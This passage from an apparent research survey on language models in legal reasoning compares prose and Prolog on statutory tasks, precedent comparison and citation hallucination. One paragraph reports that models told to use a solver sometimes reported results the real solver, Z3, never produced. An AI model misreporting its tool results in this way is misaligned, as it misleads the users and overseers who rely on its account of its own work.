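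The main results cover only hard subsets of 28 to 80 cases. To find them, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every task, and marked a task as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. After reviewers removed the unclear tasks, the researchers kept some of the rest for the hard subsets and returned the others to the training data.

The hard subsets probably favor prose, because they were selected from cases where code failed, whether or not prose would have failed too. An earlier filter favored code. When building the collection, the researchers discarded any task for which two attempts produced no working Prolog program with the right answer, so the rules that are hardest to translate into Prolog may be missing.

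The table shows the three models that the researchers single out as among the strongest overall. The columns for tax calculations and airline fees give the percentage of answers that are correct to within a dollar. The other three columns use macro-F1, which scores the two possible answers separately and averages the results, so a model gains little by always giving the same answer. Random guessing scores about 50 when both answers are equally common.

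| Model and method | Tax calculations | Airline fees | Tax yes-or-no | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, prose | 33.5 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 20.8 |
| o3, Prolog without examples | 44.4 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| o3, Prolog with examples | 15.2 | 90.8 | 29.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.1, prose | 15.9 | 28.4 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.1, Prolog without examples | 44.0 | 40.2 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 41.2 |
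| GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples | 33.1 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prose | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog without examples | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog with examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the best results as 44.4% on tax calculations and 46.6 on housing, but two scores were higher, by margins too small to matter. On housing, GPT-4.1, an older model, scored the 46.6, and GPT-5.1 scored 46.8. On tax calculations, GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, scored 45.8%.

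Every housing score is below 50, lower than a model would usually get by guessing. But this subset consists of questions that models had already failed, and the scoring counts a program that doesn't run, or a reply in an unreadable format, as a wrong answer. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong about an ordinary housing question.

The margins of error are also wide. The 95% interval for o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%. The small sample is enough to explain this, since the usual formula for 35 cases gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.444 × 0.556 ÷ 35), or about 16 points, which matches the paper's figure. Halving the margin would take about four times as many cases. The gap between o3's 44.4% with code and Claude's 41.2% in prose is therefore no evidence that either method is better for tax calculations.

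Other gaps are too large to be due to chance. Prolog with examples raised Claude's score on airline fees from 6.2% to 85.8%, but on yes-or-no tax questions Claude did far better in prose.

The types of error help explain why no method is best for every task. The researchers examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all got wrong every time they wrote Prolog. In housing, over 90% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was a wrongly recorded fact, such as a person's filing status. In airline fees, most errors involved arithmetic or thresholds. Prolog correctly adds the amounts the program specifies, but it can't correct a rule or fact that the model got wrong.

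Worked examples helped with airline fees, probably in part because every case uses the same fee schedule, so much of an example program can carry over to the next case. Shared rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the tax cases also share a statute, and there the examples cut o3's score on calculations from 44.4% to 15.2%.

### Looking up provisions with tools

Most of a long statute is irrelevant to any one case, and the definitions and exceptions that matter may be far apart. In *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues tested whether models do better when they can search for such provisions. They put the statute in a text file and gave the model tools to search the file, read selected lines and run Python code.

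The researchers tried several harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools). The table shows results on DeonticBench's hard tax calculations with one harness, Terminus-KIRA, which is designed to stop models from submitting unfinished work.

| Model | Prose, with the whole statute in the prompt | Search tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
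| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that tools help frontier models and harm weaker open-source ones, but some results do not fit this pattern. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-source model, had the highest score in the table, and Kimi K2, also open-source, improved from a low base. The benefit also did not always extend to other rules. On airline fees, Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 19% in prose to zero with the same tools.

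Some of the failures were timeouts. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, and unfinished attempts counted as wrong. Across all the tasks, open-source models ran out of time in 25% of attempts with this harness, compared with 2% for proprietary models. The choice of harness also matters. With Claude Code as the harness instead, Qwen3.5-35B scored 37% on the tax calculations, slightly above its score when working in prose.

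GPT-5.2's rise from 30% to 60% with tools, about ten more correct answers out of 35, is weak evidence of how much tools would help a model that already reasons at length. Both GPT models ran with reasoning effort set to none, so they did no extended reasoning before replying. Tools may have made up for this by letting the model work in stages. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from searching the statute and how much from calculating in Python.

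Prose scores can vary widely between studies. GPT-5.1 got 54% in this study but 16% in DeonticBench on the same set of hard tax cases. That 38-point gap is larger than any of the gains in the table, so comparing methods in a single test with the same settings is more reliable than comparing figures from separate papers.

### Refusals and the cost of mistakes

A wrong tax figure can cost far more than no figure, so accuracy alone does not show which method is safer. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme estimate the cost of a wrong figure in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, using SARA's 100 tax calculations. In the basic version with code, the model reads the statute and writes a Prolog program for each case. The system gives no answer if the program fails or takes longer than ten seconds.

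The researchers imagined a company that pays for its system's mistakes. A refusal costs the company $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes. If the system overstates the tax, the company pays the whole excess. If it understates the tax, the company pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only when the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed.

Suppose a customer owes $20,000. An answer of $21,000 costs the company $1,000, and an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600. An answer of $16,000 costs nothing, although it is $4,000 too low, so the measure is lenient toward moderate underpayments.

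| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| o3, prose | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, prose | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-coded statute | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5, hand-coded statute | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5, hand-coded statute, two answers must match | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

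GPT-5 gave more correct answers in prose than with Prolog, but it also made almost twice as many mistakes. Its estimated cost in prose was higher than that of sending every customer to a human preparer. These cost averages are uncertain because a few large errors dominate them. The margin is ±$288 for GPT-5 in prose and ±$342 for GPT-4.1 with the hand-coded statute. The estimate for o3 with Prolog is more certain, at $47 ± $22.

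In the last three rows, the system uses a Prolog version of the statute that people wrote in advance, so the model only has to translate the facts of each case, with five similar solved cases as a guide. Jurayj and colleagues leave the cost of that human work out of the $16. In the text, they give this figure for the version that requires two matching answers, but in their results table it is for a single attempt, and the matching version costs $29. The margins overlap, so it is unclear which is cheaper.

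Models can also do the one-time translation of a statute into code. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, had models turn the tax statute into formal rules and a Python program, and revise both until they gave the right answer for every training case. Models without extended reasoning then answered 76.4% of the tax calculations correctly, up from 18.8% when they worked in prose. Reasoning models reached 87.0% in prose, so the formal rules closed much of the gap between the two kinds of model, but not all of it.

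In *IMPROMPT*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) tried a compromise in which a program fixes the order of the questions and a model answers each one. On SARA's yes-or-no cases, this raised accuracy from 56% to 58% for Gemma 2 9B and from 49% to 59% for Phi-3.5 Mini. Both models are small and did little better than guessing, so these results are a poor guide to how much a strong model would gain.

A refusal is useful only if it comes in the right cases. A program can fail because of a typing error when the facts are clear, or run without error on facts that contradict each other. The most accurate models Sadowski and Chudziak tested in *Solving versus Verifying* usually missed contradictions unless asked separately to check the facts.

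Requiring a model's repeated answers to match does not replace that check. When the researchers compared three answers from the same model, disagreement revealed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, far fewer than the separate check caught. Four of the six models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers very similar, so more varied answers might have revealed more contradictions.

The check worked best on direct conflicts. The four accurate models caught about 95% or more of the contradictions between joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of those misses are defensible, because a child must meet certain tests to count as a dependent, so a parent can have a child but no dependents.

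Missing facts also remain a problem. Qwen3.7-Plus returned an empty answer for only 27% of the cases that lacked a necessary amount, and gave a tax of $0 for up to 47% of them. Asking the models to check for missing facts did not solve this, since across the six models 80% of the original cases were labeled incomplete. Some of those labels were justified, because SARA's short descriptions omit details such as age, but a warning is of little use if it appears on most sound cases.

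### What a solver can and cannot guarantee

A solver, such as the software that runs Prolog, guarantees that its conclusion follows from the rules and facts in the program, and a reader can trace the steps. A model's written reasoning doesn't give this assurance, because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

The guarantee applies only if the solver runs, which is confirmed by the solver's own output and not by the model's report. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and decide whether a statement followed from them. In one version, the prompt told the models to reach their answers by running a solver, and all five sometimes reported results that the real solver, Z3, did not give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it reported the result itself and 74.5%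 of the time when Z3 produced it, but the answers it reported itself did not come from the logic that appeared to support them.

No solver can guarantee that the program matches the law. A program for New Jersey's deposit law that defined "termination" as the day the tenant moved out would run without errors and repeat the trial judge's mistake in *Mitchell*. Prolog would not detect contradictory facts either. If one line recorded a joint tax return and another recorded a separate one, Prolog would use both wherever they fit, unless someone had written a rule against the combination.

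Common automatic checks can miss such errors. According to *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), most methods for translating law into code focus on whether the code is well formed, consistent and able to run. A version of the benefit rule that left out refugees would pass all three tests.

Better checks are possible where correct results already exist. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) translated tax forms into code, compared individual boxes with returns prepared using human-written software, and had errors repaired where they occurred. The best model alone reached 66% accuracy, while the full system got every box right on 51 returns held back for testing. Tax forms are unusually suitable for this because they already divide the work into numbered boxes with instructions and, unlike most statutes, have correct results available for comparison.

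Lawyers and logicians would sometimes disagree on the correct translation. One agreement in the study by Wang and colleagues limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. By strict logic this doesn't follow, because the agreement might not state the purpose. When the researchers relabeled their examples by strict logic, 89 changed from a definite answer to an undetermined one. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

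Another difficulty is open terms such as "good character", which the British Nationality Act requires in some cases but does not define. The 1986 program left such terms undecided and gave conditional answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A program for the New Jersey tenant could likewise leave open whether the landlord made a reasonable effort to re-let. If a language model fills in "yes" instead, the final answer may look like a proof, but it depends on the model's assessment of what is reasonable.

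### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest the following procedure for someone who has the text of the statute and a set of facts:

1. Mark every term that calls for judgment, such as "reasonable", and every word that a court may have interpreted. Keep these as stated conditions until a person has resolved them, whichever method is used.
2. Ask the model in a separate request whether any facts conflict. Then go through the rule's conditions and ask the client for any missing fact that could change the result.
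3. For a single question under a short statute, give a strong reasoning model the full text and let it write out its steps. Translating the rule into code for one case adds a step that also needs checking.
4. For a long statute with scattered definitions, try a strong model with search tools. Allow enough time, and confirm that it opened the definitions and exceptions that its answer depends on.
5. If the same rules will apply to many cases, translate them into code once and have a lawyer compare the code with the statute. Let the model extract only the facts, and take the result directly from the solver.
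6. Test the chosen method against plain prose on cases with known answers. Include people who qualify, people who don't, and at least one case for each exception. About 400 cases are needed to bring the margin of error down to five percentage points.
7. Count wrong answers and refusals separately, estimate what each would cost, and send the refused cases to a person.

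## Comparing a case with its precedents

A statute can leave open a question that only earlier decisions settle, such as what "termination" means in New Jersey's deposit law. A lawyer then has to argue that the new case is like one decision and unlike another. Researchers have turned parts of that argument into exercises with definite answers. Models from 2025 listed the differences between two cases perfectly, but even the best model picked out exactly the differences that mattered in only a third of its attempts. Given full Supreme Court opinions, the best model correctly named the overruled decisions 73% of the time.

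### Factors, HYPO and CATO

The judges in *Diogene* distinguished an earlier case because the tenants there had given the landlord time to act. Giving the landlord time is what researchers call a factor, a recurring pattern of facts that favors one side.

Most research on factors concerns American trade-secret law, where a company sues someone for taking confidential business information. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley described in 1991, compares such cases along 13 dimensions. A few of these, such as how well the company guarded its secret, vary by degree. CATO, which Vincent Aleven described in 1997, uses factors that are either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26, 13 for each side.

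The lack of a factor usually doesn't help the other side. For example, a defendant's case isn't stronger because he bribed nobody. Only security has a factor for each side. "Security measures" favors the company, and "no security measures" favors the defendant. If the company took some precautions, but too few to help its case, neither factor applies.

CATO builds an argument in three steps. One side cites the favorable decision that shares the most factors with the new case. The opponent points out a difference, or cites a decision that went the other way and is at least as similar. The first side then replies that some other fact makes up for the difference. For example, if the defendant in the precedent deceived the company and the new defendant bribed an employee, the company can say that both used improper means.

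To judge such replies, CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy under broader legal concerns. One factor can substitute for another only if both bear on a common concern. Bench-Capon explains that a reply is more persuasive the closer the shared concern is to the two factors in the hierarchy.

### When a precedent settles the new case

Sometimes there is nothing to argue about. If a company won a weaker case, a company with a stronger one should win too. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, Latin for "from the stronger". *When Precedents Clash* (2024) gives a formal version, taken from the philosopher John Horty's "result model" of precedent. Let W be the factors for the winning side in the precedent and L the factors for the losing side. Let W′ and L′ be the factors for the same two sides in the new case. The precedent settles the new case if:

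W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that favored the winner in the precedent, and no factor favoring the loser that the precedent lacked.

This test is so strict that a lawyer can nearly always find a difference that lets a court avoid a precedent, since 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. Horty's "reason model" makes precedents harder to avoid. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that this model replaces W with the subset of the winner's factors that the judge considered sufficient for the decision.

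Bench-Capon shows the difference between the result model and the reason model with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had guarded the recipe and nobody else made the drink, but others could easily have copied it. Mason won. Suppose a later company guards a recipe that others could copy, but isn't the only one making the product. Under the result model, the defendant can distinguish *Mason* because that product was unique. Under the reason model, the later company can argue that security measures were enough to outweigh the ease of copying, because the court did not mention uniqueness in its discussion of copying.

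Bench-Capon recommends comparing cases one issue at a time. Whether the recipe was valuable and whether the defendant obtained it improperly are separate questions, so a difference between two cases on one question need not weaken the precedent on the other. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every combination of factors in his model of trade-secret law, if each factor is clearly present or absent.

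### Courts, dates and conflicting precedents

Two precedents can settle the same case in opposite ways. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give this example:

| | Security measures (for the company) | Deception (for the company) | Others could reverse-engineer the product (for the defendant) | Company told outsiders (for the defendant) | Winner |
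|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Company |
| Case 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Defendant |
| Case 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

Case 3 is at least as strong for the company as Case 1, so the company should win, but it is also at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, so the defendant should win. The facts alone cannot resolve this conflict.

The courts and dates of the precedents can determine which one prevails. Suppose the English High Court is deciding Case 3, the Court of Appeal decided Case 1, and the UK Supreme Court later decided Case 2. The Supreme Court can overrule the Court of Appeal, so Case 2 prevails and the defendant wins. Suppose instead that the High Court decided Case 2. It was bound by the Court of Appeal's decision in Case 1, and Case 2 was even stronger for the company than Case 1, so the High Court had no authority to rule for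 the defendant. Lawyers call a decision that disregards a binding precedent *per incuriam*. In Case 3, the High Court should follow Case 1, and the company wins.

An overruled precedent may bind again if the court that overruled it ignored a binding decision in doing so. In Di Florio and colleagues' model, a program has to trace this chain of decisions to determine which precedents bind. The tests of language models described next leave out this history because their cases have no courts or dates.

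### A worked example

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether language models can find the differences that matter between two trade-secret cases. Ashley, who created HYPO, is one of the authors. They define the steps as follows:

- **Distinction:** a factor that helped the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or a factor that helps the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case.
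- **Effective support:** a factor supports its side on a concern through a strong or a weak link. A strong link always counts. A weak link counts unless the other side has a strong link to the same concern in the same case, which blocks it.
- **Emphasizing:** a lawyer can emphasize a distinction if it gives effective support on some concern where the other case has no effective support for the same side.
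- **Downplaying:** a lawyer can downplay a distinction if the other case has a different factor that gives the same side effective support on one of the concerns involved.
- **Significant distinction:** one that a lawyer can emphasize and an opponent cannot downplay.

The following example expands one from the paper so that each case has four factors. It uses a simplified hierarchy in which each factor bears on one concern and every link is strong except the one from the waiver.

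| Factor | Favors | Precedent (company won) | New case | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Company | Yes | No | Efforts to keep the secret |
| Deception | Company | Yes | No | Improper means |
| Identical products | Company | Yes | Yes | Use of the information |
| Company waived confidentiality | Defendant | Yes | No | Efforts to keep the secret (weak link) |
| Bribed employee | Company | No | Yes | Improper means |
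| Defendant knew the information was confidential | Company | No | Yes | Confidential relationship |
| No security measures | Defendant | No | Yes | Efforts to keep the secret |

There are three distinctions. Two are strengths that only the earlier company had: security measures and deception by the defendant. The third is a new weakness, the new company's lack of any security. The waiver is not a distinction, because it hurt only the earlier company. The bribery and the defendant's knowledge are not distinctions either, because they make the new company's case stronger.

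The missing deception is not significant. The company can downplay it by pointing to the bribery, which also shows improper means.

The missing security measures are significant because nothing else in the new case shows that the company tried to keep its secret. The defendant can emphasize their absence, and the company has no reply.

The company might try to downplay the new weakness, its lack of security measures, by arguing that the earlier company also had a secrecy problem, the waiver, and still won. But the waiver is only weakly linked to the concern about secrecy, and the earlier company's security measures are strongly linked to it. Under the blocking rule, the strong link blocks the weak one, so the lack of security is significant too.

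If the first step had found no distinctions, the precedent would have settled the case, because the two kinds of distinction are the only two ways to fail the a fortiori test.

### Results on the three tasks

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case. The tasks were to list all the distinctions, judge the role of one given distinction, and find all the significant ones. For the last two tasks, the models also received the CATO hierarchy as a text diagram. A program produced the correct answers by applying the definitions. The table gives accuracy and, for the hardest task, the average number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working toward its answer).

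| Model | Listing distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones | Reasoning tokens, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% | 7,025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% | 7,019 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% | 15,678 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% | 3,943 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% | 15,262 |
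| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30.04% | 0% | None |

In one mistake on the hardest task, gpt-oss-120b wrongly classified a distinction between a new case and its precedent as significant. The defendant had won the precedent, but the company in the new case had a factor in its favor that the earlier company lacked, identical products. The model correctly identified that the earlier company had no comparable support on whether the defendant used the information. But in the hierarchy, use of the information also supports a finding of improper means, and the earlier company had support for that finding because the defendant had used invasive techniques. The model did not account for this link, which an opponent could use to downplay the distinction.

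An answer on this task scores zero unless it contains every significant distinction and no others. A lawyer could still work from a list with three of the four correct distinctions, but it scores the same as a useless list.

Harsh scoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92.09% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 52% of the time (0.9209⁸), but it scored 23%. For the reasoning version of Qwen3, the same calculation with four distinctions gives 38%, close to its score of 34%. These comparisons are rough because each task used separately generated cases, and those for the last task may have been harder.

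The scores for judging one distinction are also hard to interpret, because the paper's description of the task differs from the prompt in its appendix. As described, the task requires a model to judge both whether a lawyer can emphasize the distinction and whether an opponent can downplay it, so random guessing would get both right about 25% of the time. That figure would be 50% with the appendix prompt, which only requires the model to judge whether the distinction is significant.

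### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* reports that models tended to use more tokens on questions they got wrong. GPT-5 averaged 45% more tokens on its wrong answers about one distinction than on its right ones (4,456 against 3,081), and 20% more on the hardest task. The pattern did not hold for every model, although Zhang and colleagues call it consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used almost the same number on right and wrong answers in the hardest one.

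Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes. Pairs of cases with more distinctions and longer chains of links would take more tokens and produce more errors even if the reasoning helped. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same questions with different limits on its reasoning. The closest comparison in the study favors reasoning, since the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length scored 79% on judging one distinction and the version that doesn't scored 30%.

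All six models date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well a late-2026 model would do. Newer models have improved greatly on the similar statutory problems discussed earlier, in which a model also receives explicit rules and has to apply several in a row. The researchers also ran gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 with less randomness than the models' developers recommend, which may have lowered their scores.

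### What the formal tasks leave out

Before a case can be described as a list of factors, someone has to read the evidence and decide which factors apply, which is often a question of degree. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, the summary of American law on which CATO largely relies, courts should consider the "extent" of the measures a company took to guard its secret. The main dispute in a case may be whether a locked drawer and a verbal warning amount to "security measures".

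The correct answers also depend on the researchers' rules, which don't always match what would persuade a judge. In CATO, a reply is weaker when the two factors share only a distant concern, but the three-task test treats all shared concerns alike. For example, identical products and invasive techniques are very different facts, and a judge might well doubt that one makes up for the other, but the test marks a model wrong if it answers that way. The study doesn't include scores for lawyers, so it is unclear how often they would agree with the test's answers.

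Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary legal work might hide the weakness they found, because a model can adapt arguments it saw in training or found through a search. That is plausible, but models might also do better with ordinary prose than with coded factors and a diagram, since prose is closer to most of what they trained on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It shows that the 2025 models often failed to carry out a stated method of comparing cases, but it doesn't measure how well they choose a precedent or argue from one in a brief.

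### Where models represent factors

Before a model can compare real cases, it has to recognize factors in ordinary text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked for signs of this inside three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B). They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as a model reads, to predict whether a passage contained a given factor.

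The study used 6,992 short passages that each express a factor and 901 that express none. A language model wrote the passages, and two other models checked the labels. Human review confirmed the labels on 217 of the 220 passages checked.

The researchers scored each classifier by how often it would rank a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In each of the three models, the best score for every one of the 26 factors was at least 0.998.

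Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In each model's middle layer, the best single feature for each factor gave an average score of 0.94 to 0.95, and five features gave about 0.99. Five random features gave only 0.53 to 0.58, so information about each factor is concentrated in a few features.

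But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the passages, with no language model, was also nearly perfect. The models' activations may therefore reflect typical wording, such as "no access controls", rather than the legal idea. The researchers propose a better test that uses passages with similar wording but different legal facts, for example where someone other than the company took the security measures.

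Some features also miss distinctions that matter in law. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best feature for "others could reverse-engineer the product" was also the best one for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". A defendant who could have worked out a secret independently may still have stolen it. Five features together may separate the two factors better than one does, and larger models may represent them differently. The researchers did not test whether switching features off changed the models' answers, so it is not known whether the models use these features when comparing cases.

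### Finding the overruled decision

Lawyers also have to know whether a precedent still stands. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether language models can tell, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from the *Constitution Annotated*. This government reference work lists a decision as overruled only when a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling it. Each pair consists of the overruling case and the decision or decisions it overruled.

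The models received the full text of the overruling case, including any dissents. The median length of these texts was 17,607 words. The models had to name what the case overruled, confirm a true statement that it overruled a particular decision, or reject the same statement with the two cases reversed. In the last two tasks they could answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

| Model | Naming the overruled decisions | Confirming the true statement | Rejecting the reversed statement |
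|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

Some wrong answers to the first task were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and a model that named only one of them got no credit. Other answers named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or one that it didn't mention at all. For a 1914 opinion, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case that wasn't decided until 1925.

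Every statement in the second task was true, and every reversed statement in the third was false. A model that always answered "false" would score 0% on the second task and 100% on the third. A high score on the third is therefore convincing only if the model also accepted many true statements, as GPT-5 did. GPT-5 still called 55 of the 236 true statements false and answered "unknown" to only three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. A lawyer would check further after an "unknown", but might rely on a wrong "false" and miss that a precedent had lost its force.

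Two results suggest that the setup affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at finding the overruled decision than at confirming it when given its name, although confirming should be easier. Qwen3 scored only 2% on the first task, even though the same version scored best at finding significant distinctions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak scores to shallow reasoning, but problems with long inputs or answer formats could also contribute.

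They also compared the first task's results by the date of the overruling case:

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 35.3% | 53.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6% | 24.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

GPT-5 was clearly worse on older cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the two later periods are almost the same, and the earliest period has too few cases to show a difference reliably. The researchers nevertheless conclude that all the models were worse on older cases, and they attribute this to old-fashioned legal language. GPT-5 may instead have memorized more of the modern overrulings during training, which could be tested directly by asking the questions without the opinion.

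In one LegalBench task, a model reads a single sentence and must decide whether it overrules an earlier decision. This is easier than finding an overruling in a full opinion. The sentence often contains a phrase such as "we overrule", and the model doesn't have to find the sentence among thousands of words or work out which decision it refers to. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the harder task.

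### Criticized, limited or distinguished

Most decisions that weaken a precedent do so without overruling it. A court may criticize its reasoning, decline to extend it or distinguish it, and a lawyer needs to know which. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested four models on 239 real examples. The labels came from Paul Hellyer's 2018 study of commercial services that track how courts treat earlier cases, and any label Hellyer considered acceptable counted as correct.

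Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, answering 79.1% correctly, and GPT-5-mini did best with 16 narrower ones, at 67.7%. These scores are less impressive because most of the examples are of one kind. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad categories, and always answering "distinguished" would have scored 55% on the narrow ones.

The most dangerous cases to miss are those in which a court overruled or otherwise invalidated the precedent, or noted that another court had done so. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recognize 9 of these 30 cases. Some other mistakes were matters of opinion. In one example, a court refused to follow a precedent because the rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model chose "criticized or questioned" and the official label was "limited or distinguished", but both are reasonable.

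Another mistake shows why it is hard to classify how a court has treated a precedent. A court discussing *Kail v. Heckler* (1984) rejected one side's overly broad reading of the case, which left the precedent as strong as before. The model misclassified this as a limit on *Kail* itself.

It isn't clear how much text the models had to read. Demir and Canbaz write in their methods section that they supplied only the paragraphs discussing the precedent, but in their limitations section that they supplied the full opinion. If the models saw only the selected paragraphs, the scores don't measure how well the models can find that discussion in a full opinion.

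A newer test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026), used paragraphs that correctly cite a case which itself distinguishes or criticizes another decision. Several models wrongly rejected these citations. The set is small and the paper describes the results as exploratory, but the mistake resembles the one about *Kail*. An opinion can contain a lot of criticism, none of which is directed at the case a lawyer wants to rely on.

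## Citing cases from memory

The precedent tests in the previous section gave the model the decisions to read, but someone who asks a chatbot to draft a court document usually supplies only the facts and leaves the model to recall the cases. Sometimes it fabricates a citation instead. Default versions of ChatGPT fabricated about 25% of their case citations in late 2023, 1.23% in mid-2024 and 6.57% in late 2025. Error rates are much higher when someone other than the model picks the case, or when researchers also count as errors real decisions that don't support the point.

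### How a false citation takes shape

A language model builds a citation piece by piece, each time adding text that is likely to come next. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example of what can go wrong: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The reference 995 F.2d 348 is real, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The false citation probably took shape roughly like this:

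1. The user asks for supporting cases. In legal writing a case name often follows a statement of law, so the model begins one.
2. Many real disputes over evidence for a grand jury have names like "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", which makes the name a likely choice.
3. "F.2d" is the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of the federal courts of appeals. It fits the court in parentheses, the Second Circuit, which covers New York and neighboring states.
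4. Volume 995 fits the year, since volume 997 also contains a decision from 1993.
5. The first page has to be some number, but neither the name nor the subject of a case gives any clue to it. The model adds a plausible one.
6. The pincite falls a few pages after the first page, as pincites often do.

The parts of the citation agree with each other, but the model never checks what is in volume 995. The same process produces correct citations for famous decisions because their names and numbers appeared together so often in the training text that the correct digits are much more likely than any others.

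Models retain less about a decision that appeared only a few times in their training data. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models gave more false answers about the obscure items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title matches nothing in training, whereas an obscure one is familiar enough to prompt a guess. The experiment did not include court decisions, but a little-known appeal is a similar kind of item.

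### Why rare facts produce errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue mathematically that such errors are normal after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a model a "hallucination". Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

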